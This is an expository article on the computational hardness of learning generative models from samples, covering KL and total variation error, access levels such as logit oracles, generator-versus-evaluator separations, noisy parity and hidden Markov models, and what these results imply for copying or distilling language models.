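# Computational hardness of learning generative models from samples, and what it means for copying a language model

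## What it means to copy a distribution, and what the copier can see

A generative model is a probability distribution that a computer can sample. A language model is a familiar example. If you ask it the same question twice, it will often give two different answers, each with its own probability. To copy a generative model is to learn its distribution, or something close to it, from what the copier can observe of the model. Developers do this when they train a small model on the outputs of a large one, which is called distillation, and competitors can try it without permission.

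Computational learning theory, which studies how much data and computing time learning tasks need, has two main findings about copying a distribution. First, some distributions cannot be learned by any efficient algorithm that sees only samples, even though the samples contain enough information to identify the distribution. The proofs assume that certain problems, most of them familiar from cryptography, are hard. Second, some of these distributions become easy to learn if the learner can choose how a string begins or read probabilities directly. Both findings depend on what counts as a copy, what counts as efficient, and what the learner can see.

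### A language model as a distribution over strings

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank*, ignore the neural network and define a language model as a probability distribution over token strings of some length T. Every possible string has a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and strings of length 100, a table of these probabilities would have about 10^470 entries, too many to store.

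The way round this is the chain rule of probability, which Tewari (2025), in *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?*, credits with the success of this whole family of models. It splits the probability of a string into next-token probabilities:

P(x₁x₂…x_T) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(x_T | x₁…x_{T−1})

The bar means "given". The identity is exact, and it also lets us sample by drawing the first token, then drawing each later token given all those before it, until the end.

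For any prefix (the tokens so far), the network computes a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to each logit and dividing by the sum of these exponentials.

A toy model has two tokens, A and B, and generates strings of length two. At the start, the logits are 1.10 for A and 0 for B. Exponentiating gives about 3 and 1, so A has probability 0.75 and B has 0.25. After A, both logits are 0, so the two tokens are equally likely. After B, the logits are 0 for A and 2.20 for B, which exponentiate to about 1 and 9 and give probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9. Multiplying the probabilities of the two tokens in each string gives the whole distribution: AA 0.375, AB 0.375, BA 0.025, BB 0.225.

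Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, because softmax divides it out. Golowich and colleagues therefore fix the constant by making the logits average zero, so that 1.10 and 0 become 0.55 and −0.55. A full list of log probabilities thus carries the same information as a full list of logits.

The text a user receives may come from a slightly different distribution than the model's own. Many systems use what Tewari calls a decoding strategy, such as top-k sampling or nucleus sampling. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens at each step, while nucleus sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose total probability exceeds a threshold. In the toy model, B follows B with probability 0.9, so nucleus sampling with a threshold of 0.85 would remove BA from the output. A copier working from that output would learn the trimmed distribution.

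### Two measures of a good copy

The total variation distance between the original P and the copy Q is half the sum of |P(x) − Q(x)| over all strings x. Equivalently, it is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q assign to the same event. If the distance is 0.01, the probability of any event, such as "the answer contains a false date", differs by at most one percentage point between the two models.

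The KL divergence is the average of log(P(x)/Q(x)) over strings x drawn from P. It measures how much longer the original's output is, on average, when compressed with a code built for the copy rather than one built for the original. Ordinary training reduces this divergence, because it equals the copy's average log loss minus the lowest loss any model could reach.

KL divergence penalizes omissions much more heavily than total variation distance does. Suppose a copy of the toy model never produces BA and gives the spare probability to BB. Its total variation distance from the original is only 0.025, but its KL divergence is infinite because the original sometimes produces a string to which the copy gives probability zero. KL divergence penalizes additions much less. A copy that follows the original's distribution half the time, and otherwise emits nonsense that the original would never write,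 has a KL divergence of only log 2, about 0.69.

By Pinsker's inequality, a small KL divergence guarantees a small total variation distance. *Stochastic Autoregressive Learning* (Doron-Arad, Mehalel and Mossel, 2026) uses the inequality in the form TV² ≤ KL/2. A KL divergence of 0.02 therefore guarantees a total variation distance of at most 0.1. The converse is false, as the toy copy with no BA shows.

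The KL divergence between two distributions over strings is the sum, over positions, of the average divergence between their next-token probabilities, with the prefixes drawn from the original. Small errors therefore add up. An average divergence of 0.001 per token comes to 1 over 1,000 tokens, at which point Pinsker's inequality guarantees very little. Doron-Arad and colleagues, who work with binary tokens, show that learning each step to accuracy ε/M is enough for accuracy ε over M steps, and they construct families of models for which this stricter per-step accuracy is essentially necessary. Because the prefixes are drawn from the original, an error after some prefix counts only in proportion to how often the original produces that prefix. A copy can be badly wrong about how to continue a one-in-a-trillion prefix and still have a KL divergence close to zero.

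### Enough data, too much work

A copier can fail statistically, because the samples contain too little information, or computationally, because extracting the information takes too long.

If the copier knows that the original belongs to some finite class F of candidate models, a simple statistical bound relates the copy's error to the number of samples. Doron-Arad and colleagues show that n complete samples are enough to produce a copy whose expected KL divergence is at most log(|F| + 1)/n, where |F| is the number of candidates. The standard way to get a bound like this is to keep every candidate, weight each by how well it predicted the data, and average their predictions. The bound grows only logarithmically with the number of candidates because each informative sample multiplies a wrong candidate's weight by a factor below one, so a modest number of samples can make the weights of a very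 large number of wrong candidates negligible.

If a secret key of 1,000 bits determines the model, there are 2^1000 candidates, or roughly 10^301. The natural logarithm of that number is only 693, so about 7,000 samples bring the expected KL divergence down to 0.1. But the method requires a calculation on every candidate. A computer that had checked a billion billion candidates every second since the Big Bang would have checked fewer than 10^36.

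The bound is higher for very large models. With a trillion 16-bit parameters, the logarithm of the number of possible models is about 10^13, so the same accuracy would take roughly 10^14 complete strings. This is an upper limit, and real models may need far fewer, but information is "plentiful" mainly for the compact families that appear in hardness proofs.

This doesn't show that a fast method is impossible, because a better algorithm than exhaustive search might exploit the structure of the class. A hardness result has to rule out every fast algorithm.

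### Efficient algorithms, one-way functions and reductions

Theorists call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, n. For copying, size usually covers the length of the strings, the length of the model's description and the inverse of the permitted error. When n is 100, an algorithm that takes n³ steps needs a million steps, while one that takes 2^n needs about 10^30. The definition is crude in extreme cases, since an algorithm that takes n^50 steps counts as efficient. It also describes how running time grows across ever larger problems, so it does not give a running time for one particular model. It is useful because it does not depend on the machine or the programming language.

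No one knows how to prove that the relevant problems lack polynomial-time algorithms, so hardness results start from an assumption. The most basic assumption in cryptography is that one-way functions exist. A function f is one-way if a polynomial-time algorithm can compute f(x) from x, but any polynomial-time algorithm given f(x) for a random x has only a negligible chance of finding an input that f maps to the same value. Multiplying two large random primes is the textbook candidate for conventional computers, because multiplication is fast and recovering the primes from the product appears to take far longer. A proof that one-way functions exist would also settle the P versus NP problem, which is one reason to assume their existence rather than try to prove it.

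A reduction, which is an argument by contradiction, connects the assumption to learning. It starts with a problem that everyone believes is hard and a fast way to turn instances of that problem into samples from some distribution in the class. If a fast copier for the class existed, one could give it those samples and use the resulting copy to solve the original problem quickly. So if the problem is hard, no such copier exists.

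Doron-Arad and colleagues give a compact example based on the hard problem of noisy parity. Each example in that problem is a random bit string x with a label recording whether a fixed secret set of positions contains an odd number of ones, but a fixed fraction η of the labels is wrong. The models to be copied are very simple. A weighted sum of the last d bits sets the probability of the next bit, and the learner sees only a prompt and the final bit of the output. The reduction rewrites each x as a longer prompt and uses the label, unchanged, as the final output bit. For some model in the class, with weights that depend on the secret, the probability that the output ends in 1 is close to 1 − η when the parity is odd and close to η when it is even. The rewritten examples therefore look almost exactly like that model's own output. A good copy would estimate the probability of a final 1 for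 most new prompts, and whether that estimate exceeds one half would reveal the parity.

The argument works because whoever rewrites the examples does not need to know the secret, and because the prompts grow only polynomially, with d of order m³ for strings of m bits. Up to logarithmic factors, d²/ε examples contain enough information to reach KL error ε, so the obstacle is computational. The theorem rules out any efficient procedure for producing a good predictor, whatever form the predictor takes, so using a different architecture for the copy would not help.

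### Four levels of access

How much the copier can see makes as much difference as how cleverly it computes.

At the lowest level, the copier gets passive samples, which are independent draws from the whole distribution, and can't choose how they begin. In the toy model, about one draw in four starts with B, so a copier who wants to know what follows B has to wait for one of those. For a particular prefix of 100 fair coin flips, the wait is 2^100 draws on average.

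With conditional samples, the copier chooses a prefix and receives a random continuation of it, so it doesn't have to wait for the prefix to appear by chance. It still has to estimate probabilities by counting. From 10,000 draws after the prefix B, it could estimate the 0.1 probability to within about 0.003, but it would almost certainly never see a token with probability one in a billion.

At the next level of access, the copier sees the probabilities themselves. Golowich and colleagues define a logit oracle, which takes any prefix and returns the log probability of every possible next token. One query after B returns the exact logarithms of 0.1 and 0.9. The copier can also multiply the probabilities along a string to get the probability of the whole string, so the oracle is an evaluator as well as a source of samples. The top level is access to the weights, the numbers inside the network,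 which lets the copier copy the model by copying a file.

Each level of access can simulate the one below it. With a logit oracle, a copier can draw continuations token by token, and conditional samples after the empty prefix are passive samples. Stronger access can change what is efficiently learnable. Golowich and colleagues note that even a very simple family of language models can express noisy parity, so if noisy parity is hard, the family cannot be learned efficiently from passive samples. They give a polynomial-time algorithm that learns it through a logit oracle.

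### What commercial interfaces return in late 2026

Golowich and colleagues describe logit queries as a format that many commercial interfaces support. The current documentation of OpenAI and Anthropic is less generous.

OpenAI's chat interface lets a caller request log probabilities for at most the 20 most likely tokens at each position of the answer, according to its reference page, *Create chat completion*. Vocabularies contain many thousands of tokens, so the caller sees probabilities for only a small fraction of them, and only along the answer the model happens to produce. According to *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI's guide for developers, log probabilities are available only when the caller sets reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna permit that setting, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not, so they return no log probabilities.

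Anthropic does not return log-probabilities for any model. Its *Create a Message*, which lists models up to Claude Fable 5.2, has no field for them. Anthropic also accepts requests written for OpenAI's software, but according to *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, it ignores the log-probability settings and leaves the corresponding part of the response empty.

According to the same page, Claude 4.7 and later models also reject any nucleus-sampling threshold other than the default, 0.99. Samples therefore come from a distribution whose least likely tokens are cut off at every step. The effect is negligible for a single token but can compound over a long string. If the cut removed a full 1 percent of the probability at each of 300 tokens, about 95 percent of strings sampled from the untrimmed distribution would contain at least one forbidden token, and the total variation distance between the two distributions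 would be about 0.95.

Both companies have also moved away from letting callers write the start of an answer. Anthropic once promoted this feature, known as prefill, as a "unique ability" in *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*. A caller could follow a multiple-choice question with "The best answer is (" and the model would continue from the bracket. According to Anthropic's *Claude API errors*, Claude 4.6 and later models reject such requests and require the conversation to end with a user message. The ban does not cover older models such as Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic makes one exception for the newer models. After a refusal, the caller may retry on another model and include the partial answer that the first model wrote, but cannot choose its wording.

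OpenAI's chat reference lists no option for continuing a partly written answer. OpenAI's earlier Completions interface took text and extended it, which is close to what theorists call drawing a conditional sample. OpenAI labelled that interface "legacy" and said it had no plans to release new models on it. The *Deprecation notice* on OpenAI's developer forum gives 28 September 2026 as the shut-off date for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, babbage-002 and davinci-002, which had remained on the interface.

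Callers can still write the prompt more or less as they like. If the thing to copy is the map from questions to distributions over answers, the prompt is a chosen prefix, because the caller is free to choose the question. But the interface wraps the caller's text in markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins, so the caller can't choose how the answer starts. A caller who wants to know how the model would continue an answer with an improbable opening has to repeat the request until that opening appears. If its probability is one in a million, that takes about a million requests.

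Asking the model to begin with those words is only a partial substitute, because the request becomes part of the context. The probabilities after that opening may therefore differ from what they would be without the instruction.

Reasoning models add another obstacle. According to Anthropic, Claude produces reasoning steps before its final answer, and the interface returns them encrypted; Anthropic rejects a request if the caller has edited the latest steps. On models that always reason first, such as Claude Opus 5.5, even the first visible word of the answer follows a long stretch of tokens that the caller did not choose and cannot read in full.

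## Producing samples versus computing probabilities

The difficulty of copying a language model depends on what the copy has to do as well as on what the copier can observe. The copy might have to produce new strings, or it might have to compute the probability of any given string. For some distributions, producing strings is easy but computing their probabilities is computationally infeasible, and for others the reverse is true.

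### The definitions of 1994

Kearns, Mansour and colleagues (1994) built a theory of learning around the difference between producing samples and computing probabilities in *On the Learnability of Discrete Distributions*. Their distributions range over strings of n bits. A generator is a circuit, a fixed network of logic gates, that turns uniformly random bits into a string drawn from the distribution. An evaluator is a circuit that takes a string and outputs its probability. The number of gates stands in for running time, so a generator or evaluator is efficient if its size is at most polynomial in n.

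The learner knows a class of distributions that contains the target, D, but not which member D is. It can draw from D as often as it likes, and each draw takes one time step. It also receives an error bound ε and a failure probability δ. In time polynomial in n, 1/ε and 1/δ, it must output a circuit, and with probability at least 1 − δ the KL divergence from D to that circuit's distribution must be at most ε. For comparison, the divergence from D to n fair coin flips is at most n bits. A class is efficiently learnable "with a generator" if some algorithm meets these conditions by outputting a generator, and "with an evaluator" if some algorithm does so by outputting an evaluator.

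Whether the task is learning with a generator or learning with an evaluator, the learner sees only draws from D. The words "generator" and "evaluator" describe what it must output, so "learning with an evaluator" does not let the learner look up D's probabilities, though the phrase is easy to misread that way. The learner does not see the random bits behind each draw either, as Xiao (2010) points out in *Learning to create is as hard as learning to appreciate*. Later definitions are harder to misread. *A super-polynomial quantum-classical separation for density modelling* (2022) gives the learner samples and asks for either kind of output, while *Free Fermion Distributions Are Hard to Learn* (2023) specifies the learner's source of information separately from the type of output. Letting the learner query probabilities, as with a logit oracle, changes the source of information.

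With unlimited computing time, either kind of output could be converted into the other. As Tewari explains, someone with a generator that uses r random bits can run it on all 2^r inputs and count how often a given string comes out. Someone with an evaluator can sample by working through the probabilities of all the strings. Both conversions take exponential time in general, and with 200 random bits the count needs about 10^60 runs.

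### Circuits of OR gates

A random n-bit string can be generated from hidden random bits using n OR gates, one for each bit of the string. Each gate reads at most k of the hidden bits and outputs 0 only if all of them are 0. Several gates can read the same hidden bit, which makes their outputs correlated. To sample a string, we draw the hidden bits at random and run the gates.

Kearns and colleagues show that a learner can reconstruct such a circuit exactly from draws. The learner first uses the frequency of zeros to work out how many inputs each gate has. A gate that reads j hidden bits outputs 0 with probability 1/2^j, so a gate that outputs 0 in an eighth of the draws has three inputs. The possible frequencies (a half, a quarter, an eighth and so on) are far enough apart that the learner can distinguish them with on the order of 2^k draws.

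To find out which inputs two gates share, the learner looks at how often both output 0. Both do so only when every bit that feeds either gate is 0, so the frequency depends on how many distinct bits feed the pair. Suppose each gate has three inputs. If they share none, there are six distinct bits, and both gates output 0 in 1 draw out of 64. If they share one, there are five, and the frequency is 1 in 32. If they share two, it is 1 in 16. In 3,200 draws, the learner would see about 50, 100 or 200 such cases, which are hard to confuse.

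The learner has to look at triples of gates as well as pairs, and in principle at larger groups. For example, three gates with three inputs each might overlap in one bit per pair, and this could be the same bit every time or three different bits. Together the gates have seven distinct inputs in the first case and six in the second. Checking every group would take exponential time. Kearns and colleagues avoid this with a combinatorial theorem by Kahn, Linial and Samorodnitsky, which implies that the overlaps in groups of at most 2 log k + 2 gates determine the overlaps in all larger groups. For k = 4 that means groups of up to six gates. The algorithm adds one gate at a time. It sorts the hidden bits it has already placed into blocks that feed the same gates, and works out how many bits from each block feed the new gate. It can pick any bits within a block because they are interchangeable.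 For fixed k the running time grows roughly as n², but it grows faster than exponentially in k.

The learner now has the entire circuit, except for the names of the hidden bits, and its copy has a KL divergence of zero. But the learner still can't efficiently compute the probability of a string, because that problem is #P-hard for gates with three or more inputs.

#P (pronounced "sharp P") is a class of counting problems. Each asks how many solutions a puzzle has, where checking a proposed solution is easy. A problem is #P-hard if a fast method for it would yield a fast method for everything in the class. Such a method would also solve every problem in NP, since anyone who can count solutions can tell whether there are any.

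The proof starts from formulas such as (x₁ or x₂) and (x₂ or x₃), in which every clause joins two variables and there are no negations. Setting every variable to 1 satisfies any such formula, but counting all the solutions is as hard as any problem in #P. Kearns and colleagues build a circuit with one hidden bit for each variable and another, called a switch, for each pair of variables. For each pair, the circuit outputs a copy of the switch and the OR of the switch and the two variables.

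An output string then encodes a formula. The string has the switch at 0 for each pair of variables that appears as a clause and at 1 for every other pair, and all its OR outputs are 1. Where a switch is 1, the OR output is automatically 1, so the pair imposes no condition. Where a switch is 0, the OR output is 1 only if at least one of the two variables is 1, which is exactly the condition in the clause. The probability of the string is therefore the probability of those switch values times the fraction of assignments that satisfy the formula.

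In the example, three variables make three pairs, so the switches all take the required values with probability 1/8. Five of the eight assignments satisfy the formula, so the string has probability 1/8 × 5/8 = 5/64. Anyone who could compute that probability could multiply it by 64 to get the number of satisfying assignments.

The circuit is fixed for each number of variables, and only the string changes with the formula. So unless small circuits can solve every problem in #P, no efficient evaluator exists, and neither knowing the circuit nor any amount of data or training would produce one.

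However, the theorem applies only to exact probabilities. With 20 variables there are 190 switches, so each string in the proof has a probability of at most 2^−190. These strings are so rare that an approximate evaluator could be wrong about all of them and still have a small KL divergence. Kearns and colleagues therefore call it "unlikely", rather than impossible, that an efficient algorithm could learn the class with an evaluator.

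If we replace the OR gates with parity gates, which output 1 when an odd number of their inputs are 1, the difficulty disappears. Every output bit is then either a parity of some earlier output bits or a fresh coin flip. The learner goes through the bits from left to right and solves linear equations to find out which kind each one is. The result is both a generator and an evaluator. A string that breaks one of the equations has probability 0, and any other string has probability 1/2^c, where c is the number of fresh coin flips.

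### Hidden coins and copies that store their data

No efficient evaluator exists for the OR-gate construction. Kearns and colleagues also describe a construction, which they call the hidden coin, where an efficient evaluator exists but no efficient learner can find it.

Let N be the product of two large primes, p and q. A number is a quadratic residue modulo N if it is the remainder of some square after division by N. The distribution also has a bias r and a fixed non-residue z. To make a draw, pick a random x that has no factor in common with N. With probability r, output x² mod N, which is a residue. Otherwise output zx² mod N, which is a non-residue. Every draw also includes N. The coin flip is hidden in whether the number is a residue. Someone who knows p and q can check this quickly. The quadratic residuosity assumption, which is standard in cryptography, says that no efficient algorithm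 can do it from N alone. (For the coin to stay hidden, z must also have a Jacobi symbol of 1. Anyone can compute this quantity, and another value would give the flip away.)

For example, when N = 21, the residues are 1, 4 and 16, and multiplying them by z = 5 modulo 21 gives 5, 20 and 17. If r = 0.9, each residue has probability 0.3 and each of the other three numbers has probability 1/30.

The learner can produce new draws without finding out which numbers are residues. It stores a sample, and to generate a draw it picks a stored number at random and multiplies it by a fresh random square. Multiplying by a square never turns a residue into a non-residue or the reverse, so the new number has the same hidden flip as the stored one. In the tiny case, 17 times 4 is 68, which is 5 modulo 21. The copy outputs residues exactly as often as they occur in the stored sample, and a sample of order 1/ε²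 brings that frequency within ε of r.

Kearns and colleagues omit the proof that an evaluator is hard to learn, but one can reconstruct it from the case r = 1. Anyone can simulate draws from that distribution by squaring random numbers, without knowing the primes. If a learner could turn such draws into a good evaluator, the evaluator would have to assign most residues close to their true probability. Since probabilities add up to 1, little probability would remain for the non-residues. To test a number y, we would multiply it by several random squares and compute the evaluator's probabilities for the products. High values would mean that y is a residue, so this test would contradict the assumption that residues are hard to distinguish from non-residues.

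The stored sample is the odd part of this result, because learning theorists usually connect learning with compression. By a principle they call Occam's razor, an algorithm that always finds a short explanation for a large enough sample is a learning algorithm. The converse also holds in PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, where a learner must label new examples after seeing labelled ones. Any class that an efficient algorithm can learn also has an efficient learner whose output grows only with log(1/ε), so that learner can discard most of the examples it saw.

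The hidden-coin learner stores its entire sample. For ε = 0.01 that is about 10,000 numbers, which take up about 2.5 megabytes if N has 2,048 bits. Someone who knew the primes could count the residues and write down N, z and an estimate of r to two decimal places, which would take less than a kilobyte. The learner can't shorten its copy this way because it can't tell the residues from the other numbers. Kearns and colleagues conjectured that for any efficient learner of this class, the size of the copy must grow as some power of 1/ε.

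Naor later proved, in the 1996 talk *Evaluation May Be Easier Than Generation*, that such classes exist. According to Tewari, every efficient and accurate generator for Naor's class must have size at least order 1/ε. This settles the general question but not the conjecture about hidden coins. Because Naor's proof relies on pseudorandom generators, Tewari considers it open whether naturally arising distributions always have succinct copies.

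The example also shows that a model can store its training data and still rarely repeat it. The hidden-coin copy contains its whole training sample, yet almost every number it outputs is new, and its output distribution is close to the original's.

### Naor's converse

Generation is the easier task in both separations so far. Evaluation can also be easier, even though running a process seems to require less than analysing it. The main result of the same talk by Naor is a class for which an efficient algorithm can learn an evaluator but not even an approximate generator.

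In Tewari's account of the construction, public information is enough to compute the probability of any outcome, but producing a new valid outcome requires inverting a cryptographic function, which cryptographers believe is infeasible without a secret key. The original has the key built in, so it generates valid outcomes easily. A copier without the key can learn to recognize valid outcomes and compute their probabilities, but it can't feasibly produce new ones.

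The obvious workarounds fail. The copier could propose random strings and keep the ones its evaluator accepts, but if only one string in 2^100 is valid, it would need about 2^100 proposals on average to find one. It could also repeat the samples it has seen, but if the original spreads its probability evenly over 2^100 valid strings, a copy that repeats 10,000 of them has a total variation distance from the original of almost exactly 1, the maximum.

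Uniform generation is a related problem that doesn't involve learning. Given a circuit that accepts some strings and rejects others, the task is to sample evenly from the accepted ones. *Samplability makes learning easier* (2025) notes that this could be hard even if every such circuit has a small generator, because the generator might be hard to find. The same distinction separates the OR gates, which have no efficient evaluator, from the hidden coins, which have one that no efficient learner can find. *PAC Learning to Sample* (2026) studies a learning version, where the acceptance rule is unknown. The learner sees random accepted strings and must output a circuit that samples from all of them, to within a small total variation distance.

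Xiao observes that single classes give conflicting evidence about which task is harder, and so compares generation with PAC learning on the richest class, all circuits up to a given polynomial size. If an efficient algorithm could learn a generator for every distribution in this class, another could learn to label examples for every rule in it, provided that the examples can be sampled efficiently. The proof uses cryptography to show that such a generator-learner would make it possible to invert any efficient circuit. One could then learn a circuit that produces labelled examples and use inversion to extract a labelling rule from it. So learning to generate is not easier in general than learning to label. For circuits of arbitrary polynomial size, the 1994 paper already shows that both kinds of learning are impossible if one-way functions exist.

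### Why an autoregressive copy is also an evaluator

A language model that generates from left to right can both produce samples and compute probabilities. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) defines a language model as a function that maps a prefix and a token to the probability that the token comes next. By the chain rule, the same function can be used to sample a string or to compute its probability, and each takes one pass over the string.

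Few other types of model offer this. According to Tewari, normalizing flows do, but generative adversarial networks turn random noise into an output and attach no probability to it. Variational autoencoders give only a lower bound on the probability, and computing the probability is typically intractable for diffusion models. An evaluator makes it easy for a copier to test the copy. Comparing the average log probabilities that two copies give to fresh samples from the original shows which copy has the smaller KL divergence from the original, and by how much.

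Such an evaluator computes the probability of a token string, but the same text can usually be split into tokens in several ways. The probability of the text is the sum of the probabilities of all these token strings, and *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) treats computing that sum as a separate problem. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) distinguishes computing next-token probabilities efficiently from answering questions about complete sequences. Finding the most probable complete string, or sampling under a condition on the whole string, can still be hard.

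Having to both produce samples and compute probabilities also restricts which distributions an efficient autoregressive model can represent. It can represent parity-gate distributions, since every bit is either a parity of earlier bits or a fresh coin flip. The distributions generated by the OR-gate circuits have no exact autoregressive form of polynomial size unless small circuits can solve #P. Under the same cryptographic assumptions as before, no efficient learner can output a good autoregressive copy for hidden coins or for Naor's class.

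A generator and an evaluator together are not enough for an autoregressive model, which must also compute the probability of every prefix, a sum over all the ways the string could continue. Cao and Vempala give an example where this is the obstacle in appendix B of their paper, whose main theorem is about how well next-token training can fool limited tests. The text reads "The prime factors of m are p₁ × p₂", where p₁ and p₂ are random primes of n/4 digits each, p₁ is the smaller, and m is their product.

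Such sentences are easy to produce. We test random numbers until we find two primes, multiply them, and write the sentence. It is also easy to compute the probability of a complete sentence. We check that the factors are prime, are in order, and multiply to m. Every sentence that passes has the same probability, except those in which the two primes are equal.

A program that picks 83 and 97 first can write 8051 and then the factors. A program that writes the sentence from left to right, using only the text so far, has to factor 8051 after writing it. This is easy for four digits, but no known method on conventional computers comes close to factoring a product of two random 300-digit primes. A model with correct next-token probabilities would reveal the smaller prime digit by digit, because a prefix such as "The prime factors of 8051 are 8" has a positive probability only if the smaller prime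 starts with an 8. Cao and Vempala assume that no polynomial-time algorithm factors more than 1 percent of such products once the primes are long enough. They conclude that for long enough strings, the output of any efficient autoregressive model is at a total variation distance of at least 0.99 from the true distribution.

*Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026) credits the factoring example to Wu (2023) and proves the same kind of result for any one-way function f. The strings consist of f(X) followed by X, where X is a random string of n bits. The model only has to sample the next token, not compute probabilities as in Cao and Vempala's result. Even so, every polynomial-size model that works from the visible prefix alone has a KL divergence of more than log₂ n bits from the target.

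The proof uses the model to invert f. To invert a value y, an attacker gives the model y as a prefix and samples a continuation. In the true distribution, a valid inverse always follows y. If the model produces a valid inverse with probability p, then checking whether f maps the continuation back to y distinguishes the two distributions, and the data-processing inequality implies that the KL divergence is at least log₂(1/p). A model within 10 bits of the target would therefore invert f with probability at least 1/1,024, which is too often for f to be one-way.

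*Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (Mazor, Morgan and Pass, 2026) gives a similar example about compression. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that looks random. A text made of the long string followed by the seed compresses perfectly, because the seed determines the whole text. Yet no efficient autoregressive model comes close to the distribution of such texts, because it has to predict the long string before it sees the seed.

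All these examples depend on the order of writing. The sentence about primes is easy to write from left to right if the factors come first and the product last. Arnon and colleagues also consider models that can insert tokens anywhere in the text, so that they can write the factors and then put the product in front of them. Enough private memory also solves the problem. Carrying k hidden bits from one step to the next helps little when k is small, because a model without memory can simulate this with extra computation that grows as 2^k, a factor of about a thousand for ten bits. With enough bits to hold two large primes, the simulation is no longer efficient.

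Reasoning text that the user never sees can serve as this memory. A model that picks two primes in its reasoning, multiplies them and then writes the visible sentence can follow the prime-factor distribution closely. The probability of the visible sentence is a sum over all the reasoning that could have led to it, so the model can generate the sentence without being able to compute its probability efficiently. If factoring is hard, a copier that trains an ordinary left-to-right model on the visible sentences alone, with no reasoning of the model's own, will fail to match their distribution however many sentences it collects.

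## Noisy parity and hidden Markov models

Unlike the sentences about prime factors, some distributions have a small left-to-right model that would copy them perfectly, but no known method finds that model quickly from samples. The standard example is noisy parity, also called learning parity with noise (LPN). Doron-Arad and colleagues use this problem in their reduction.

In the noisy parity problem, each example is a random string of n bits with a label. The correct label is 1 if a secret set of positions, the same for every string, contains an odd number of ones, and 0 otherwise. Each label is wrong with a fixed probability η below one half. The task is to predict the correct labels of new strings.

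For example, if n is 99 and η is 0.1, the distribution to copy is over 100-bit strings, each made up of 99 fair coin flips followed by a label that is wrong 10 percent of the time. There are 2^99 possible secret sets, or about 6 × 10^29.

### Elimination, with and without noise

When every label is correct, the secret is easy to find. Write sᵢ = 1 if position i is in the secret set and sᵢ = 0 if it is not. An example with string x and label y is then a linear equation in 99 unknowns:

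s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + … + s₉₉x₉₉ = y (mod 2)

About 110 random examples almost always contain 99 independent equations. Gaussian elimination, which adds equations together to remove one unknown at a time, solves them in about a million steps.

The method works because the label of a sum of strings is the sum of their labels, modulo 2. Suppose the strings have three bits and the secret positions are 1 and 3. The strings 110 and 011 both have label 1. Adding them position by position, modulo 2, gives 101, and adding their labels gives 0, the correct label of 101. A learner can therefore find the label of any new string that it can write as a sum of old ones.

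Adding noisy labels together makes errors more likely. A sum of two labels is correct if both are right or both are wrong, which has probability 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82 at 10 percent noise. Blum, Kalai and Wasserman show in *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem, and the Statistical Query Model* that a sum of k labels is correct with probability ½ + ½(1 − 2η)^k, where η is the noise rate. Elimination typically writes a new string as a sum of about 50 old ones. At 10 percent noise, the corresponding sum of 50 labels is correct with probability 0.500007, hardly better than a guess.

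The samples still contain enough information to determine the secret. The entropy of the noise, H(η), is the uncertainty in bits about whether a given label is wrong. For η = 0.1 it is 0.47, so each label supplies at most 0.53 bits of information, and a 99-bit secret takes about 190 samples. With 300, the true set almost certainly fits the labels better than any other, and a learner with unlimited time could find it by trying all 2^99 sets.

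A copier who gives up and outputs 100 fair coin flips misses the parity, which is the only thing to learn, yet the copy does not look bad by the usual measures. The first 99 bits have exactly the right distribution, and the only error is that the label matches the parity with probability 0.5 instead of 0.9. The KL divergence is 1 − H(0.1), or 0.53 bits, while the worst possible value for coin flips on strings of this length is 100 bits. The total variation distance is 0.4, the difference between the two label probabilities.

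### A small machine that generates the strings

Kearns and colleagues showed that a very simple device, a probabilistic finite automaton, generates noisy parity examples. The automaton has a finite number of states, and each state has two exits, labeled 0 and 1, each with its own probability. As it moves between states, it outputs the label of each exit it takes.

For noisy parity, the states form two tracks, with one state per track at each position. The automaton is on track 1 when the secret positions so far contain an odd number of ones, and on track 0 otherwise. Each of the first 99 bits it outputs is a fair coin flip. At a secret position, outputting a 1 moves the automaton to the other track, and outputting a 0 keeps it on the same one. At any other position, it stays on its track whichever bit it outputs. After 99 bits, it outputs the number of its track with probability 0.9 and the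 other bit with probability 0.1.

The device needs 199 states. Anyone who has it can follow a string along the tracks to compute its probability, which is either 0.9 × 2^−99 or 0.1 × 2^−99, and can compute the next-bit probabilities after any prefix just as easily. The distribution therefore has a small generator, a small evaluator and a small autoregressive model, and the only difficulty is finding them from samples.

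A hidden Markov model (HMM), long used in speech recognition and genomics, is a close relative of the automaton. At each step it emits one symbol and moves at random to its next hidden state, and both the symbol and the move depend only on the current state. An HMM for noisy parity therefore has to include the current bit in its state as well as the running parity. *Learning nonsingular phylogenies and hidden Markov models* (Mossel and Roch, 2006) uses four states at each position, one for each combination of bit and parity, and the rule for moving between states changes from position to position. *Learning Hidden Markov Models Using Conditional Samples* (Kakade, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2023) uses one rule throughout by making the position part of the state, which takes 400 states for strings of 100 bits.

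The problem is no easier when the learner has one long text instead of many short ones. *On Learning Finite-State Quantum Sources* (Juba, 2009) builds a version of the problem from a simple quantum system measured repeatedly. The system returns to its starting state after each labelled string, so a single long output is equivalent to a series of independent samples.

### How a good evaluator gives the secret away

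The Noisy Parity Assumption is that, for some fixed noise rate below one half, no efficient algorithm learns parities from random examples. Under this assumption, Kearns and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can learn probabilistic automata with an evaluator.

The reduction resembles the one by Doron-Arad and colleagues but doesn't need to rewrite the data, since noisy parity examples are already samples from a two-track automaton. An efficient learner would output an evaluator from these examples. To label a new string x, the reduction uses the evaluator to compute the probabilities of x followed by 0 and x followed by 1, and chooses the label with the higher probability.

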